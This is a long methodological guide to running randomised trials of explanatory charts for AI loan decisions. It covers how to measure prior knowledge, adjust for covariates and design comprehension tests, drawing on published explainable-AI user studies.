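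Taking a test can also prepare people to read the loan chart. Someone who has just worked out what a bar to the left of zero means will look for such bars in the chart. The comparison stays fair if both arms take the test, but the result then applies to people who have had some practice. The lender could give the test a few days earlier, or give it to a random half of the participants and check whether the chart's effect differs between the two halves.

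### Self-ratings and scored tests

It is much quicker to ask people how much they know. A survey described in *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults* did this with one statement, "I have a solid understanding of artificial intelligence", which people rated from 1 to 6. It also included a 31-question multiple-choice test of what they actually knew.

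Self-ratings of AI literacy hardly agree with test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that had measured both in the same people and found a correlation of 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16. The evidence is thin, since all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire. The largest also reported a p-value that doesn't match its correlation.

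*Meta AI literacy scale* reports the highest of the three correlations, 0.21 among 120 adults, and takes it as confirmation that its questionnaire overlaps with tested knowledge. The two do overlap, but a correlation of 0.21 means that each measure accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with different questions. They gave 288 teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a scored test on the same areas of AI literacy. The correlations between self-ratings and test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.24 across the various parts. Imperfect measures make correlations look weaker than they are, but correcting for the reliabilities in the study would raise the highest only to about 0.35. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly and scored relatively low, while another 59 rated themselves low and scored near the average. These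 groups suggest that a lender who sorted participants by self-rating would misplace many of them. They don't prove that anyone was overconfident in absolute terms, because they are defined relative to other teachers.

Scored tests agree with each other much better. AICOS, a 51-question test introduced in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test and at 0.04 with self-ratings. Verí reports that a 12-question version now has norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. If the lender's online applicants had a median of 11, the lender would know its panel was unusually well informed about AI.

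Self-reports are a poor substitute for a test of skill, but they are a sensible way to collect facts, such as how many years someone has worked in lending. They can also measure confidence, which may affect whether a person overrules the AI.

### The interaction model

Once the lender has a score for each participant, it can include that score in its analysis. A standard model is:

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·X + b3·T·X + error

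Y is the participant's score on the ten-question test about the model's behaviour. T is 1 for people who saw the chart and 0 for everyone else. X is a covariate, a characteristic measured before assignment. Here it is the participant's score from 0 to 10 on a graph-reading test. The error covers everything else that affects Y, such as luck or tiredness.

Imagine that the trial produces these estimates:

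| Coefficient | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b0 | 3.0 | Average score without the chart for someone with a graph-reading score of 0 |
| b1 | 0 | Effect of the chart on someone with a graph-reading score of 0 |
| b2 | 0.4 | Difference in score, without the chart, for each extra point of graph reading |
| b3 | 0.25 | Extra benefit from the chart for each extra point of graph reading |

The chart's effect on a person is b1 + b3·X. Someone who scores 4 in graph reading gains one point from the chart, and someone who scores 8 gains two.

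The coefficient b1 is the chart's effect on people who can't read graphs at all, so b1 = 0 doesn't mean that the chart fails to help everyone else. If the lender subtracts the average graph-reading score from everyone's X before fitting the model, b1 becomes the effect on a person of average skill, which is usually more useful.

The model can also help explain a difference between audiences. If officers average 8 in graph reading and applicants average 4, the chart will help officers twice as much, even if knowledge of lending makes no difference. A lender that attributed the gap to applicants' lack of lending knowledge might add a glossary when applicants needed a simpler chart. Measuring graph reading lets the lender check for this, although the two audiences may still differ in ways it didn't measure.

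The coefficient b3 needs cautious reading too. Estimating it usually takes many more participants than estimating the average effect. It can also reflect the test's scoring limit more than differences between people, because skilled readers who already score 9 without the chart have almost no room to improve. Since the lender didn't assign graph-reading skill at random, b3 doesn't show that teaching people to read graphs would make the chart more useful.

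Estimating b3 requires both arms. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) showed 18 computer-science students AI-written explanations of what happens inside a language model. They found no significant correlation between a student's experience with such models and comprehension, and suggested that their system had reduced barriers for less experienced people. The correlation was 0.30, but with only 18 students its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.67. Novices also answered 95% of the questions correctly, so experts had little room to do better. Since every student received explanations, the study couldn't show whether novices would have done worse without them.

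### Restricting, stratifying and adjusting

The lender could control for prior knowledge by admitting only people with similar knowledge to the study. This would make scores less noisy, but the results wouldn't cover everyone who will receive the chart.

Stratified randomisation assigns people to arms in separate blocks for each group (stratum), such as good and poor graph readers. It balances the arms without excluding anyone, and it matters most in small trials. If ten of 20 officers are good graph readers, ordinary random assignment to two arms of ten will split the good readers 7 to 3 or worse about 18% of the time. Stratification can guarantee five in each arm. In a trial with 200 people, half of them good readers, ordinary random assignment almost never produces a split as uneven as 70 to 30.

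Stratification fails when researchers try to balance too many traits. Five traits with two levels each create 32 strata, so 40 officers would average little more than one per stratum. Most blocks would never fill, and the groups would be little better balanced than without strata. One or two traits are enough, and the analysis should include them. The software must also score each participant's test before assigning them to a group, which is awkward in some survey tools.

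Covariate adjustment deals with prior knowledge in the analysis. The lender fits the model above, with or without the interaction, and so compares people with similar graph-reading scores. In a randomised trial the main benefit is precision. For a covariate with a correlation of r with the outcome, the standard error of the estimated effect changes roughly like this:

standard error after adjustment ≈ standard error before × √(1 − r²)

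Adjusting for a scored test that correlates 0.5 with the outcome cuts the standard error by about 13%, as much as recruiting a third more people would. Adjusting for a self-rating that correlates 0.1 is equivalent to recruiting only 1% more. This is a practical reason to give every participant a three-minute scored test.

Adjustment can't show how people missing from the sample would respond. If every officer reads graphs well and every applicant reads them badly, the model will still estimate how an applicant with an officer's skill would respond, but only by extending a straight line beyond the data. Adjustment can also mislead if the lender tries several covariates and keeps the set that makes the chart look best, so the lender should choose them in advance. Peters and Carman warn that leaving out relevant variables can produce false positives, while including too many can hide real effects.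 One more covariate uses up very little of the data when there are several hundred applicants, but five would use up a large part of it when there are only 20 officers.

### Why later measurements don't belong in the model

The lender must adjust only for things measured before the participant saw the explanation. It can use a graph-reading score from ten minutes earlier because the chart can't have changed that score. The chart can change anything measured afterwards, and adjusting for such a measurement can remove a real effect or create a false one.

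The choice of whom to compare can easily remove an effect from the results. If the chart works by teaching people that credit use matters, and the lender compares only people who know this equally well, most of the chart's benefit will not show up.

Grouping participants by an answer they give after seeing an explanation can create a false effect. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to see a chart explaining its model or to see no chart. Each arm has 50 applicants who are comfortable with numbers and score 8, and 50 who aren't and score 5. The chart doesn't change anyone's score, but it makes some applicants feel informed. Afterwards the lender asks, "Do you understand how the model works?" Without the chart, only the 50 comfortable applicants say yes, and they average 8. With the chart, those 50 and 25 of the others say yes, and together they average 7. Among applicants who say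 yes, the chart therefore appears to lower scores by one point, because it changed who said yes and the two groups are no longer comparable.

*How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) reports that, in its loan-approval case, giving a language model extra causal information had no detectable effect on how interpretable people found its explanations (p = 0.81). The effect became significant after adjustment for people's trust and curiosity. Noise reduction alone could explain this change only if trust and curiosity accounted for about 98% of the variation in the ratings, so the adjustment more likely changed the estimate itself. Explanations might alter people's trust in a tool, so the adjusted result is convincing only if people rated their trust before reading any.

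Excluding people based on later answers causes the same problem. Celar and Byrne (2023) excluded 49 people from the second of four experiments in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* for reporting strong beliefs at the end. Participants answered a question about the topic of the cases they had seen, either drink-driving or chemicals, so the two questions may well have removed different kinds of people.

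### Invented domains

Researchers can also choose a subject that nobody knows anything about. For *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) designed an online game to test counterfactual explanations, reasoning that every participant would be new to the task. Players feed a herd of imaginary creatures by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A machine-learning model determines whether the herd grows or shrinks after each meal, and players have 12 feedings to work out which meals make it grow.

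In the first experiment, growth depended on three plants. All players saw a summary of their choices after every second feeding, and one arm also saw a counterfactual, a similar choice that would have worked better. Among the 39 people analysed, those with counterfactuals improved steadily, while nobody in the other arm ended with more than two creatures, the lowest number the game allowed. In the second experiment, growth depended on only two plants. Some people learned without counterfactuals, but those who had them still did better.

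Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), in *For Better or Worse*, used the simpler rule to compare kinds of counterfactual. They assigned 161 people to four arms of 40 or 41. The first arm learned what would have worked better, the second learned what would have worked worse, the third saw one of each, and the fourth received only the summary. They assigned people in a fixed order instead of at random, which is probably harmless among strangers online.

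People who were told what would have been better outperformed the summary-only arm from the fourth feeding onwards, and eventually outperformed the other two arms as well. Those who were told both what would have been better and what would have been worse also outperformed the summary-only arm in the last five rounds. Those told only what would have been worse did not do significantly better than those given no explanation. Ratings of the feedback hardly differed between arms (p = 0.147), despite these differences in performance.

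In a quiz after the game about which plants mattered, people without explanations had the highest average, 6.7 out of 10, against 6.6 for people who had learned what would have been better. Kuhl and colleagues had removed "I do not know" answers from the analysis, and a relatively high proportion of people without explanations had given them. Removing these answers again selected participants after treatment, and the researchers suggest that those who remained may have been the most knowledgeable. Counting "I do not know" as no correct answer would have kept everyone in the comparison.

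In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) also used aliens, but to study what makes an explanation hard to use. Their explanations were lists of rules linking an alien's circumstances to suitable foods or medicines. The researchers varied how long the lists were, how many new concepts they defined and how often conditions recurred. All participants saw explanations, so the study did not test whether having an explanation was better than having none.

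New concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds, compared with around 10 seconds for longer lists. Repeated conditions made little difference. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. People also answered faster when a concept was spelled out inside a long rule than when it had its own name and definition. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and the result is a warning to designers who add definitions to make an explanation simpler.

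### From aliens to loan applicants

Lage and colleagues tested whether their findings held in both of their invented subjects, food and medicine. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one subject, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive for medicine. The researchers took this as a sign that general principles for designing explanations may exist. This is encouraging, but the two subjects had deliberately parallel rules and questions, so the agreement shows that changing the words made little difference. We can't infer from it how a doctor with 20 years of experience would read such rules about a real patient.

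Experiments can better isolate the effect of prior knowledge by presenting the same cases with familiar or unfamiliar labels. Celar and Byrne showed people an app's decisions about whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Other participants saw the same numbers and logic relabelled as a judgement about chemical safety, with pH in place of units of alcohol and an obscure technical rating in place of a full or empty stomach. Each person studied 16 decisions with either counterfactual or causal explanations ("because he drank on a full stomach"), then predicted 16 new ones.

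People correctly predicted 66% of the app's decisions in cases about alcohol and 56% in cases about chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the difference may reflect what people already knew about drinking. Neither type of explanation led to better predictions than the other, and the data gave no clear sign that familiarity with the subject changed this (p = 0.34). So a comparison between explanations may carry over to another subject even when the scores don't. But everyone in this experiment had an explanation, so it couldn't test whether familiarity changes the benefit of having one.

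When Celar and Byrne reversed all the app's decisions to make them wrong, the pattern also reversed. People made fewer correct predictions about alcohol than about chemicals, and found the explanations for alcohol less helpful. They knew enough about drinking to see that something was wrong, but a false explanation about chemicals could seem plausible to them.

The main limit of an invented domain is probably that participants know too little to spot bad advice. A player who has never fed an alien can't tell when the AI's advice about feeding one is absurd, whereas catching bad advice is a large part of a loan officer's job. The Alien Zoo is therefore suited to testing whether people can learn a new rule from an explanation, but not whether an explanation helps them reject a mistake.

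An invented domain may favour some explanations over others. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that Alien Zoo players learned more from the counterfactuals closest to their own choices than from ones chosen to be plausible. Plausibility may matter more in lending, because applicants will dismiss unrealistic advice, such as doubling their income within a week, whereas players have no prior expectations about the leaves in Alien Zoo.

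A researcher can also keep the structure of a real decision but remove most of the detail. In *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz used an investment game in which one player decides whether to hand over money and another decides whether to repay it. The game resembles lending, and real payments give people a reason to care, but knowledge of banking and stereotypes about borrowers have less influence on their decisions. A lender could use a game like this to choose between two explanatory charts, then test the better one on real loan applications.

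### Randomising knowledge

Researchers can test whether knowledge itself changes how people use an AI by giving that knowledge to randomly chosen participants. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, did this using a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend money to each other through a website. Non-experts chose investments with the help of an AI assistant, and some could also consult knowledge collected from expert decision-makers.

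People with this knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and trusted it less, but their overall investing performance was no better. Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 60 participants and three conditions: knowledge on a separate display, knowledge built into the assistant, or neither. The thesis reports that people with the knowledge did perform better. The two accounts may use different measures or groupings, so the finding about reliance, on which they agree, is safer.

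Randomly assigning access to a page of expert advice gives better evidence about cause than comparing bankers with students. But consulting the page is very different from having made thousands of loans. An experienced loan officer readily recalls what she knows when something looks odd, whereas a novice has to think of looking it up.

Varying knowledge alone also doesn't show whether it makes an explanation more useful. For that, the lender would have to vary both the chart and the knowledge, which researchers call a factorial design. It could randomly give half the applicants a short lesson on credit scoring, and randomly show half of each group the chart. The average test scores might look like this:

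| | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| **No chart** | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| **Chart** | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The chart adds half a point without the lesson and two points with it. In the model above, X would now be 1 for people who had the lesson, and b3 would be the difference, 1.5 points. Because the lesson was assigned at random, the lender could say that the lesson made the chart more useful, which it couldn't say about existing knowledge.

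### Tutorials

Many studies give everyone a tutorial so that people don't fail just because they have never seen that kind of chart. A tutorial can narrow differences in skill and reduce noise, but the trial then tests the chart with training rather than the chart alone. If the lender plans to post the chart to applicants without any training, a trial with a ten-minute tutorial will probably overstate how much the chart helps them.

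The population changes even more if researchers exclude people who don't learn from the tutorial. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people, gave them a tutorial and up to two sets of three practice questions, and kept only those who got a whole set right. After they also removed six people who took more than five minutes on a single question, 367 remained. The practice requirement was meant to exclude people who were rushing through for the money. It surely excluded many of them, but it must also have excluded some who tried and couldn't follow the lists of rules. The results therefore describe people who can learn to use such lists within a few minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that the requirement may have raised accuracy overall.

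The lender could avoid most of this by keeping everyone who finishes the tutorial and using the practice score as a covariate. It would then see whether the chart helps people who struggled with the practice questions, since they are the customers most likely to call and ask what the chart means. If it excludes people, it should do so before assignment and report how many it turned away.

Both arms need the same tutorial, with examples from outside the domain being studied. In a study of loan decisions, using a credit application to explain feature-importance charts would give the comparator arm part of the information the charts are meant to provide. A chart of what makes one flat more expensive than another would teach the same skill without revealing anything about loans.

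## Measuring comprehension

The lender plans to use a ten-question test as its primary outcome but hasn't yet written the questions. The test should measure comprehension, which is what a person can correctly state or predict about the AI system. The lender first has to decide what it wants people to understand, because an applicant could read every bar on the chart correctly and still be unable to predict which other applicants the model would reject.

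### The explanation, the output and the model

In 2025 a group of researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to work on reusable experiments for testing explanations. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, summarise what the group proposed. One speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 properties that 160 publications proposed for evaluating explainable AI. He wanted researchers to pay more attention to what they were measuring people's understanding of: the explanation, the output or the model. The lender could write a question about each:

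| What the person understands | Sample question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | The bar for use of available credit reads −14. What does that mean? | It accounts for 14 points of the shortfall from the average score |
| The output | Which fact did most to lower this applicant's score? | Her use of available credit |
| The model | Here is a new applicant, without a score or chart. Will the model approve her? | Whatever the model decides |

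People in the comparator arm never see a bar, so they can't fairly answer the first question. The lender should build its primary outcome from questions that both arms can attempt, mostly questions about the model. Questions about the chart are still useful in the chart arm, because if people there fail the main test, their answers show whether they misread the chart or read it correctly but learned little from it.

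People also need to see enough examples before they can answer questions about the model. Each chart describes one applicant, and a person who has seen only one chart has little basis for predicting the next decision. When Xuan and colleagues asked nine interviewees to predict a second applicant's score from the first applicant's explanations, all nine assumed that the trends they had seen would hold for other applicants. The lender should therefore let people study a dozen or so applications before the test.

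Ratings of understanding can depend on what people are asked to rate. In their loan study, Cau and Spano asked people to rate separately how well they understood the loan attributes, the AI's information and the explanations. Ratings for the loan attributes did not differ between arms. But people shown counterfactual explanations felt they understood the AI's information less well than people who saw the AI alone (p = 0.039), and felt they understood their explanations less well than people shown feature-based ones (p = 0.015).

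### Kinds of question

Researchers test comprehension in six main ways:

| Test | Example from the loan trial | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Which fact lowered this score the most? | Share correct |
| Recall | From memory, tick the facts the model uses | Facts ticked correctly, less those ticked wrongly |
| Forward simulation | Will the model approve this applicant? | Share that match the model's output |
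| Counterfactual simulation | Change one fact so that the model approves her | Whether the output changes, and how big a change the person made |
| Transfer | Will the model approve this self-employed applicant? (People have studied only employees.) | Share that match the model's output |
| Error prediction | Is the model's decision on this application a mistake? | Share of mistakes caught, and share of correct decisions wrongly flagged |

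Factual questions are easy to write and mark, but the explanation often contains the answer. They can also favour one explanation from the start. If the lender compared its feature-importance chart with a counterfactual by asking only which fact mattered most, the chart would almost certainly score higher. The questions should be based on what the audience needs to do, and a rejected applicant mainly needs to know what to change.

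Recall questions test whether people remember anything from an explanation. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked people to pick the five facts an app used from a list of ten. Someone guessing at random would get two or three right. A more serious problem is that people may remember details without being able to use them, or may use an explanation whose details they don't remember. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) interviewed 24 students for *Rules or Weights?* and found that some ignored the numerical weights and remembered only which way each fact pushed the prediction. A test asking for the weights would have missed the knowledge these students were using.

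A counterfactual simulation usually has many right answers, and a drastic change often works even if the person understands very little. An applicant who sets her credit use to zero may be approved without knowing that 40% would have been enough, so the lender should record the size of the change as well as its result.

A transfer test shows whether people know which parts of what they learned about one model apply to another. *Transferable XAI* gives the example of two models, one that predicts heart disease and one that predicts diabetes. Body mass index affects both risks at the same rate, but chest pain is more indicative of heart disease. If every question concerned body mass index, a person who assumed that the models were identical would get full marks. The test therefore needs some questions where what people learned about the first model still holds and others where it doesn't.

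Error prediction requires knowledge of lending as well as of the model, which gives officers an advantage over applicants. The lender can reduce this advantage by telling everyone whether the borrower repaid and asking whether the model would have got that case right. The lender also needs both scores in the table, because someone who never flags an error will be correct on 90% of the decisions if the model is right on 90% of them.

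### Correcting for guessing

If a question has two possible answers, people who know nothing will get half of them right. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing correctly. Her score p will be:

p = k + (1 − k) × c, and therefore k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

If the model approves half the test applications and a participant predicts 65% of its decisions correctly, her score corrected for guessing is (0.65 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.30. This is equivalent to knowing 30% of the answers and guessing the other 70%, with half of those guesses correct. With four equally likely options, the same 65% would give a corrected score of 0.53.

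The two labels need to be balanced for this to work. If the model approves 80% of the test applications, someone who always answers "approved" will score 80%, and a score of 65% will look respectable even though it is worse than that.

The correction makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't strengthen the evidence. With two options, it doubles both the difference between the arms and its standard error, so the p-value stays the same. It also assumes that people who don't know an answer guess blindly. People misled by an explanation can score below chance, as participants who saw concepts did in the study by Sixt and colleagues. Their score of 32.2% becomes −0.36 after the correction, and the lender should report such negative scores unchanged instead of rounding them up to zero.

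If a "don't know" response counts as a wrong answer, cautious people will score lower than people who guess. A chart that only made applicants more willing to guess would then raise their scores. The lender can avoid this by asking everyone to answer every question and recording their confidence separately.

### When experts already know the answer

In a forward simulation, the correct answer is the AI's output, even if the AI is wrong. Suppose the lender's model makes the right decision on 90% of applications, and a loan officer can always tell who will repay. If she ignores the chart and gives the right decision every time, she matches the model on 90% of cases and appears to understand it very well, although she has learned nothing about it.

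The lender can fix this by choosing cases so that the model is wrong on half of them:

| | Cases the model gets right | Cases the model gets wrong | Score if the model is right on 90% of cases | Score if the model is right on 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who ignores the chart and decides correctly | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Officer who has learned how the model behaves | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

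An officer who ignores the chart predicts the model's decisions better than one who learned from it when the cases are ordinary, but does no better than guessing on the selected cases. The selection also makes comparisons between audiences fairer, because applicants lack the professional knowledge that officers can use to predict the model's decisions in ordinary cases.

The labels should stay balanced too. If eight of the ten questions are forward simulations, the lender could include two good borrowers the model approves, two good borrowers it refuses, two bad borrowers it approves and two bad borrowers it refuses. Stumpf and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether an applicant who was refused a loan would have repaid it. To find these cases, the lender can run the model on loans it made before it had the model, since it knows whether those were repaid.

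A test like this contains far more of the model's mistakes than the officers would meet at work, so they shouldn't see the model's answers until the end. Otherwise they may decide that the model is unreliable and start predicting mistakes everywhere. To estimate how well the officers would predict ordinary decisions, the lender can weight their score on the cases the model gets right by 0.9 and their score on the cases it gets wrong by 0.1.

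### Testing with and without the explanation

If the chart stays on the screen, participants can answer a forward-simulation question by arithmetic, without really understanding how the model treats applicants. In the original example, the bars add up to −12, and subtracting 12 from the average of 60 gives 48, which is below the 55 needed for approval.

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested people both ways. It assigned 335 participants to three conditions: no explanation, importance scores without a direction, or signed scores like those in the lender's chart. The AI classified wines, forests or people's incomes from five facts. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then made 36 predictions. The two groups given explanations could see them for 18 of these predictions and not for the other 18, in random order.

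The results were generally encouraging, though they varied somewhat between the three subjects. After the explanations were removed, people who had practised with either kind still predicted the AI's answers better than people who had never had one, so what they learned lasted at least within a session of about 35 minutes. While the explanations were in view, people with signed scores did significantly better than the group with no explanations and slightly better than people with unsigned scores.

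Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted models of several reasoning strategies to each person's answers. When people could see the signed scores, the only strategy that fitted, apart from random answering, was adding up the scores. Once the scores disappeared, only 32–65% still seemed to reason this way, depending on the subject, and the rest seemed to rely on a few facts they thought important. High comprehension scores from people who can see the explanation may therefore mainly show that they can compare bar lengths.

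Among participants given unsigned scores, 22–35% seemed to ignore the explanation they were shown. About 14% of participants answered as if at random, although everyone had passed a screening test. These strategies were inferred from patterns of answers, so the percentages are rough.

The rules-versus-weights study shows that removing an explanation can have a much larger effect with one format than with another. Its 340 participants learned about an AI that classified wines or mushrooms. They were given a decision tree (the rules), a list of numbers to multiply by each fact and add up (the weights), or a mixture of both. Every participant saw explanations at some point, so the study can compare the formats but can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

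Bin Rawshan and colleagues balanced the AI's two labels and chose cases so that each explanation agreed with the AI 90% of the time. This kept any format from having an advantage just because it described the AI more accurately. A person who followed the explanation perfectly would therefore score 90%, or 0.80 after correction for guessing.

People correctly predicted 78.7% of the AI's answers about mushrooms with the decision tree in view and 63.9% without it. Corrected for chance, their score fell from 0.57 to 0.28, so about half of their above-chance accuracy depended on seeing the tree. For wine, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9% without the tree. People given weights instead of a tree did about as well whether or not the weights were in view.

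The better format therefore depended on both the subject and the test. On mushrooms, with the explanations in view, rules scored 78.7% and weights 65.6%. On wine, without them in view, weights scored 72.3% and rules 63.9%. This may be because the AI's behaviour was closer to a simple sum for wine than for mushrooms.

The participants also changed one fact about each case to try to change the AI's answer. On wine, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time and people with rules 26.8%. On mushrooms, the formats didn't differ significantly. The score counted only whether the answer changed, and people with rules made smaller changes, probably because they remembered the tree's thresholds. The tree only approximates the AI, so a change that just crosses one of its thresholds may not change the AI's answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from caution instead of poorer understanding.

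Whether the lender should remove its chart during the test depends on how people will use it. Officers who will have a chart beside every application should have one in the test. An applicant reads her refusal once and may apply again months later, so she should take the test without the chart. Removing the chart also gives both arms the same questions and screens. If time allows, the lender can test people both with and without the chart, using different applications, to show whether a poor score comes from forgetting the chart or from never having understood it.

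### Conclusions the explanation doesn't support

People can answer every question about what a chart shows and still draw false conclusions from it. To catch this, a test needs questions whose answers aren't in the explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2023 study, gave 200 people two statements about each of four explanations of a model that predicted disease. Participants could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

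The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement in each pair but not the other. For example, one chart ranked the model's features by overall importance, and the statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise her predicted risk of diabetes. The chart shows how much each feature matters but not whether raising it raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the correct answer is "cannot infer".

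Importance charts and maps of how the output changes when two facts vary were the easiest explanations to read, but also the most likely to mislead. When an explanation showed whether a statement was true, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, but when it didn't, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. Each person saw only one statement of each type per explanation, so some of the differences between explanations may come from how the statements were worded.

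*Explanation Navigator*, by Xuan and colleagues, asked more questions. Each of its 316 participants answered ten questions about two applicants for a higher credit limit, and six of the ten had the correct answer "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants saw either a feature-importance chart or curves showing how the score would change if one fact varied. Some first used a chatbot that explained what their chart or curves could not show, and others used one that also provided an explanation that did answer their question. Nobody had a chatbot during the test. These were the results for the feature-importance chart:

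| Arm | Questions the chart could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and a brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also offered another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Without a chatbot, people recognised fewer than a third of the questions that the chart couldn't answer. With the curves, they recognised 16.4% without a chatbot, 34.3% with the first chatbot and 60.6% with the second.

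The chatbot groups may have improved partly because they learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Most of the questions they asked went beyond what their explanation showed, so the chatbots told them many times that the explanation couldn't help. But this habit alone would have made them do worse on the questions the chart could answer, and they did better on those. They also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may have helped.

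A test like this needs separate scores for the two kinds of question, because someone who always answered "cannot tell" would score 60% overall. The paper's combined scores are also less dependable than its separate ones. For the chart with a brief note, the paper reports 49.3% overall, but four questions at 67.6% and six at 28.7% average 44.3%.

The lender could use such questions to choose between two versions of its chart. They work less well for comparing the chart with no chart, because the correct answer can differ between the arms. People who see the chart can answer "Which fact lowered her score the most?", but people who see only the score should say that they can't tell. The lender should keep these questions out of its primary outcome and report them separately.

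### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking people whether they understand is much simpler than testing them, but their answers can be wrong because of the illusion of explanatory depth, described by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises their work, people feel they know how bicycles and zips work until someone asks for a detailed explanation, and then their confidence drops sharply.

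Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers for the same illusion. Participants used a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP explanations, each about a single case, to work out how the AI behaved in general. Their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), it fell consistently when people had to apply what they thought they knew.

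The timing of the rating therefore matters. A rating before the test measures how informed the chart makes people feel, and a second rating afterwards shows how much of that feeling remains. A hard test may lower anyone's rating, so the lender should compare the fall in the chart arm with the fall in the comparator arm.

Warren and colleagues compared test scores with ratings in a trial of 127 people. Participants predicted whether an app would judge someone to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They made 40 predictions with feedback after each one, then 40 more on new people without feedback or explanations. The feedback in the first phase differed between the three arms:

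| Arm | Example of feedback | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With 3 units instead of 4, John would be under the limit | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Across both phases, people given counterfactual explanations predicted significantly better than people given descriptions (p = 0.003). The causal group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. However, the causal group was the least satisfied and least trusting, with ratings well below those of the counterfactual group (p = 0.002 for satisfaction). Ratings alone would therefore have clearly favoured counterfactual over causal explanations, although the two groups' test scores differed little.

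Satisfaction isn't quite the same as self-rated understanding, although the satisfaction scale that Warren and colleagues used includes a question about understanding. Studies that measured self-rated understanding directly have also found that ratings and test scores can change independently. In one study described in the 2022 survey, explanations that revealed a model's inner workings improved test scores but had no significant effect on how well people said they understood.

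In the *Explanation Navigator* study, the chatbot that only explained the limits of the importance chart improved its users' scores. But those users rated the chart as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, probably because they had noticed what was missing.

Ratings could be especially misleading when a study compares audiences. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites a finding that AI novices benefit less from explanations than experts but are more prone to unjustified satisfaction. If this were true of the lender's applicants, they could be happier with a chart than its officers were, despite learning less from it.

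The Dagstuhl group nevertheless recommends measuring both self-reported and observed understanding. It argues that the gap between them is worth knowing because people who overestimate their understanding may use a system too much, while those who underestimate it may use the system too little. The group also suggests asking how confident people are in each answer, and analysing questions individually instead of adding up the correct answers, since some questions may be harder.

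The lender could ask people how confident they are in each answer, as a percentage, and subtract the share of correct answers from the average confidence. On a question with two options, the scale should start at 50%, because that is the chance of guessing correctly. Suppose people without the chart are 60% confident and 60% correct, while people with it are 80% confident and 65% correct. They learned a little from the chart, but they now overestimate their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

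### Piloting the test

A badly designed test can hide an explanation's effect, so the lender should try its questions on a small group before the trial. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* tested its questions on 12 researchers from the authors' own centre and then on 15 people from the online panel it planned to use. Colleagues are good at noticing ambiguous wording, but they can't show how hard a question is for the public.

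It helps to have some people think aloud as they answer. Before the main *CoAX* study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues listened to 20 students do this and found that some looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the facts about each case. A person can get several answers right this way, and researchers couldn't tell from her score alone.

The next check is each question's difficulty, which is the share of people who answer it correctly. If 98% get a question right without the chart, that question can't show that the chart helps. If about half get a two-option question right even with the chart, they may all be guessing. With 15 people these shares are very rough, since a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With 50 people the margin is about 14 points.

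Each audience needs its own pilot, because a test that suits applicants may be so easy for officers that they have little room to improve. The X-ray cases may have had this ceiling effect for radiologists. A floor effect is the opposite problem, where a test is so hard that nearly everyone scores close to chance. In the alcohol study, people with descriptions alone got 59% right, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Explanations had plenty of room to help, but the small gains suggest that the task was difficult for everyone.

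The lender should also check the test's reliability, which is how consistently it separates people who understand more from people who understand less. If the average correlation between questions is r, the reliability of a test with n questions is roughly:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

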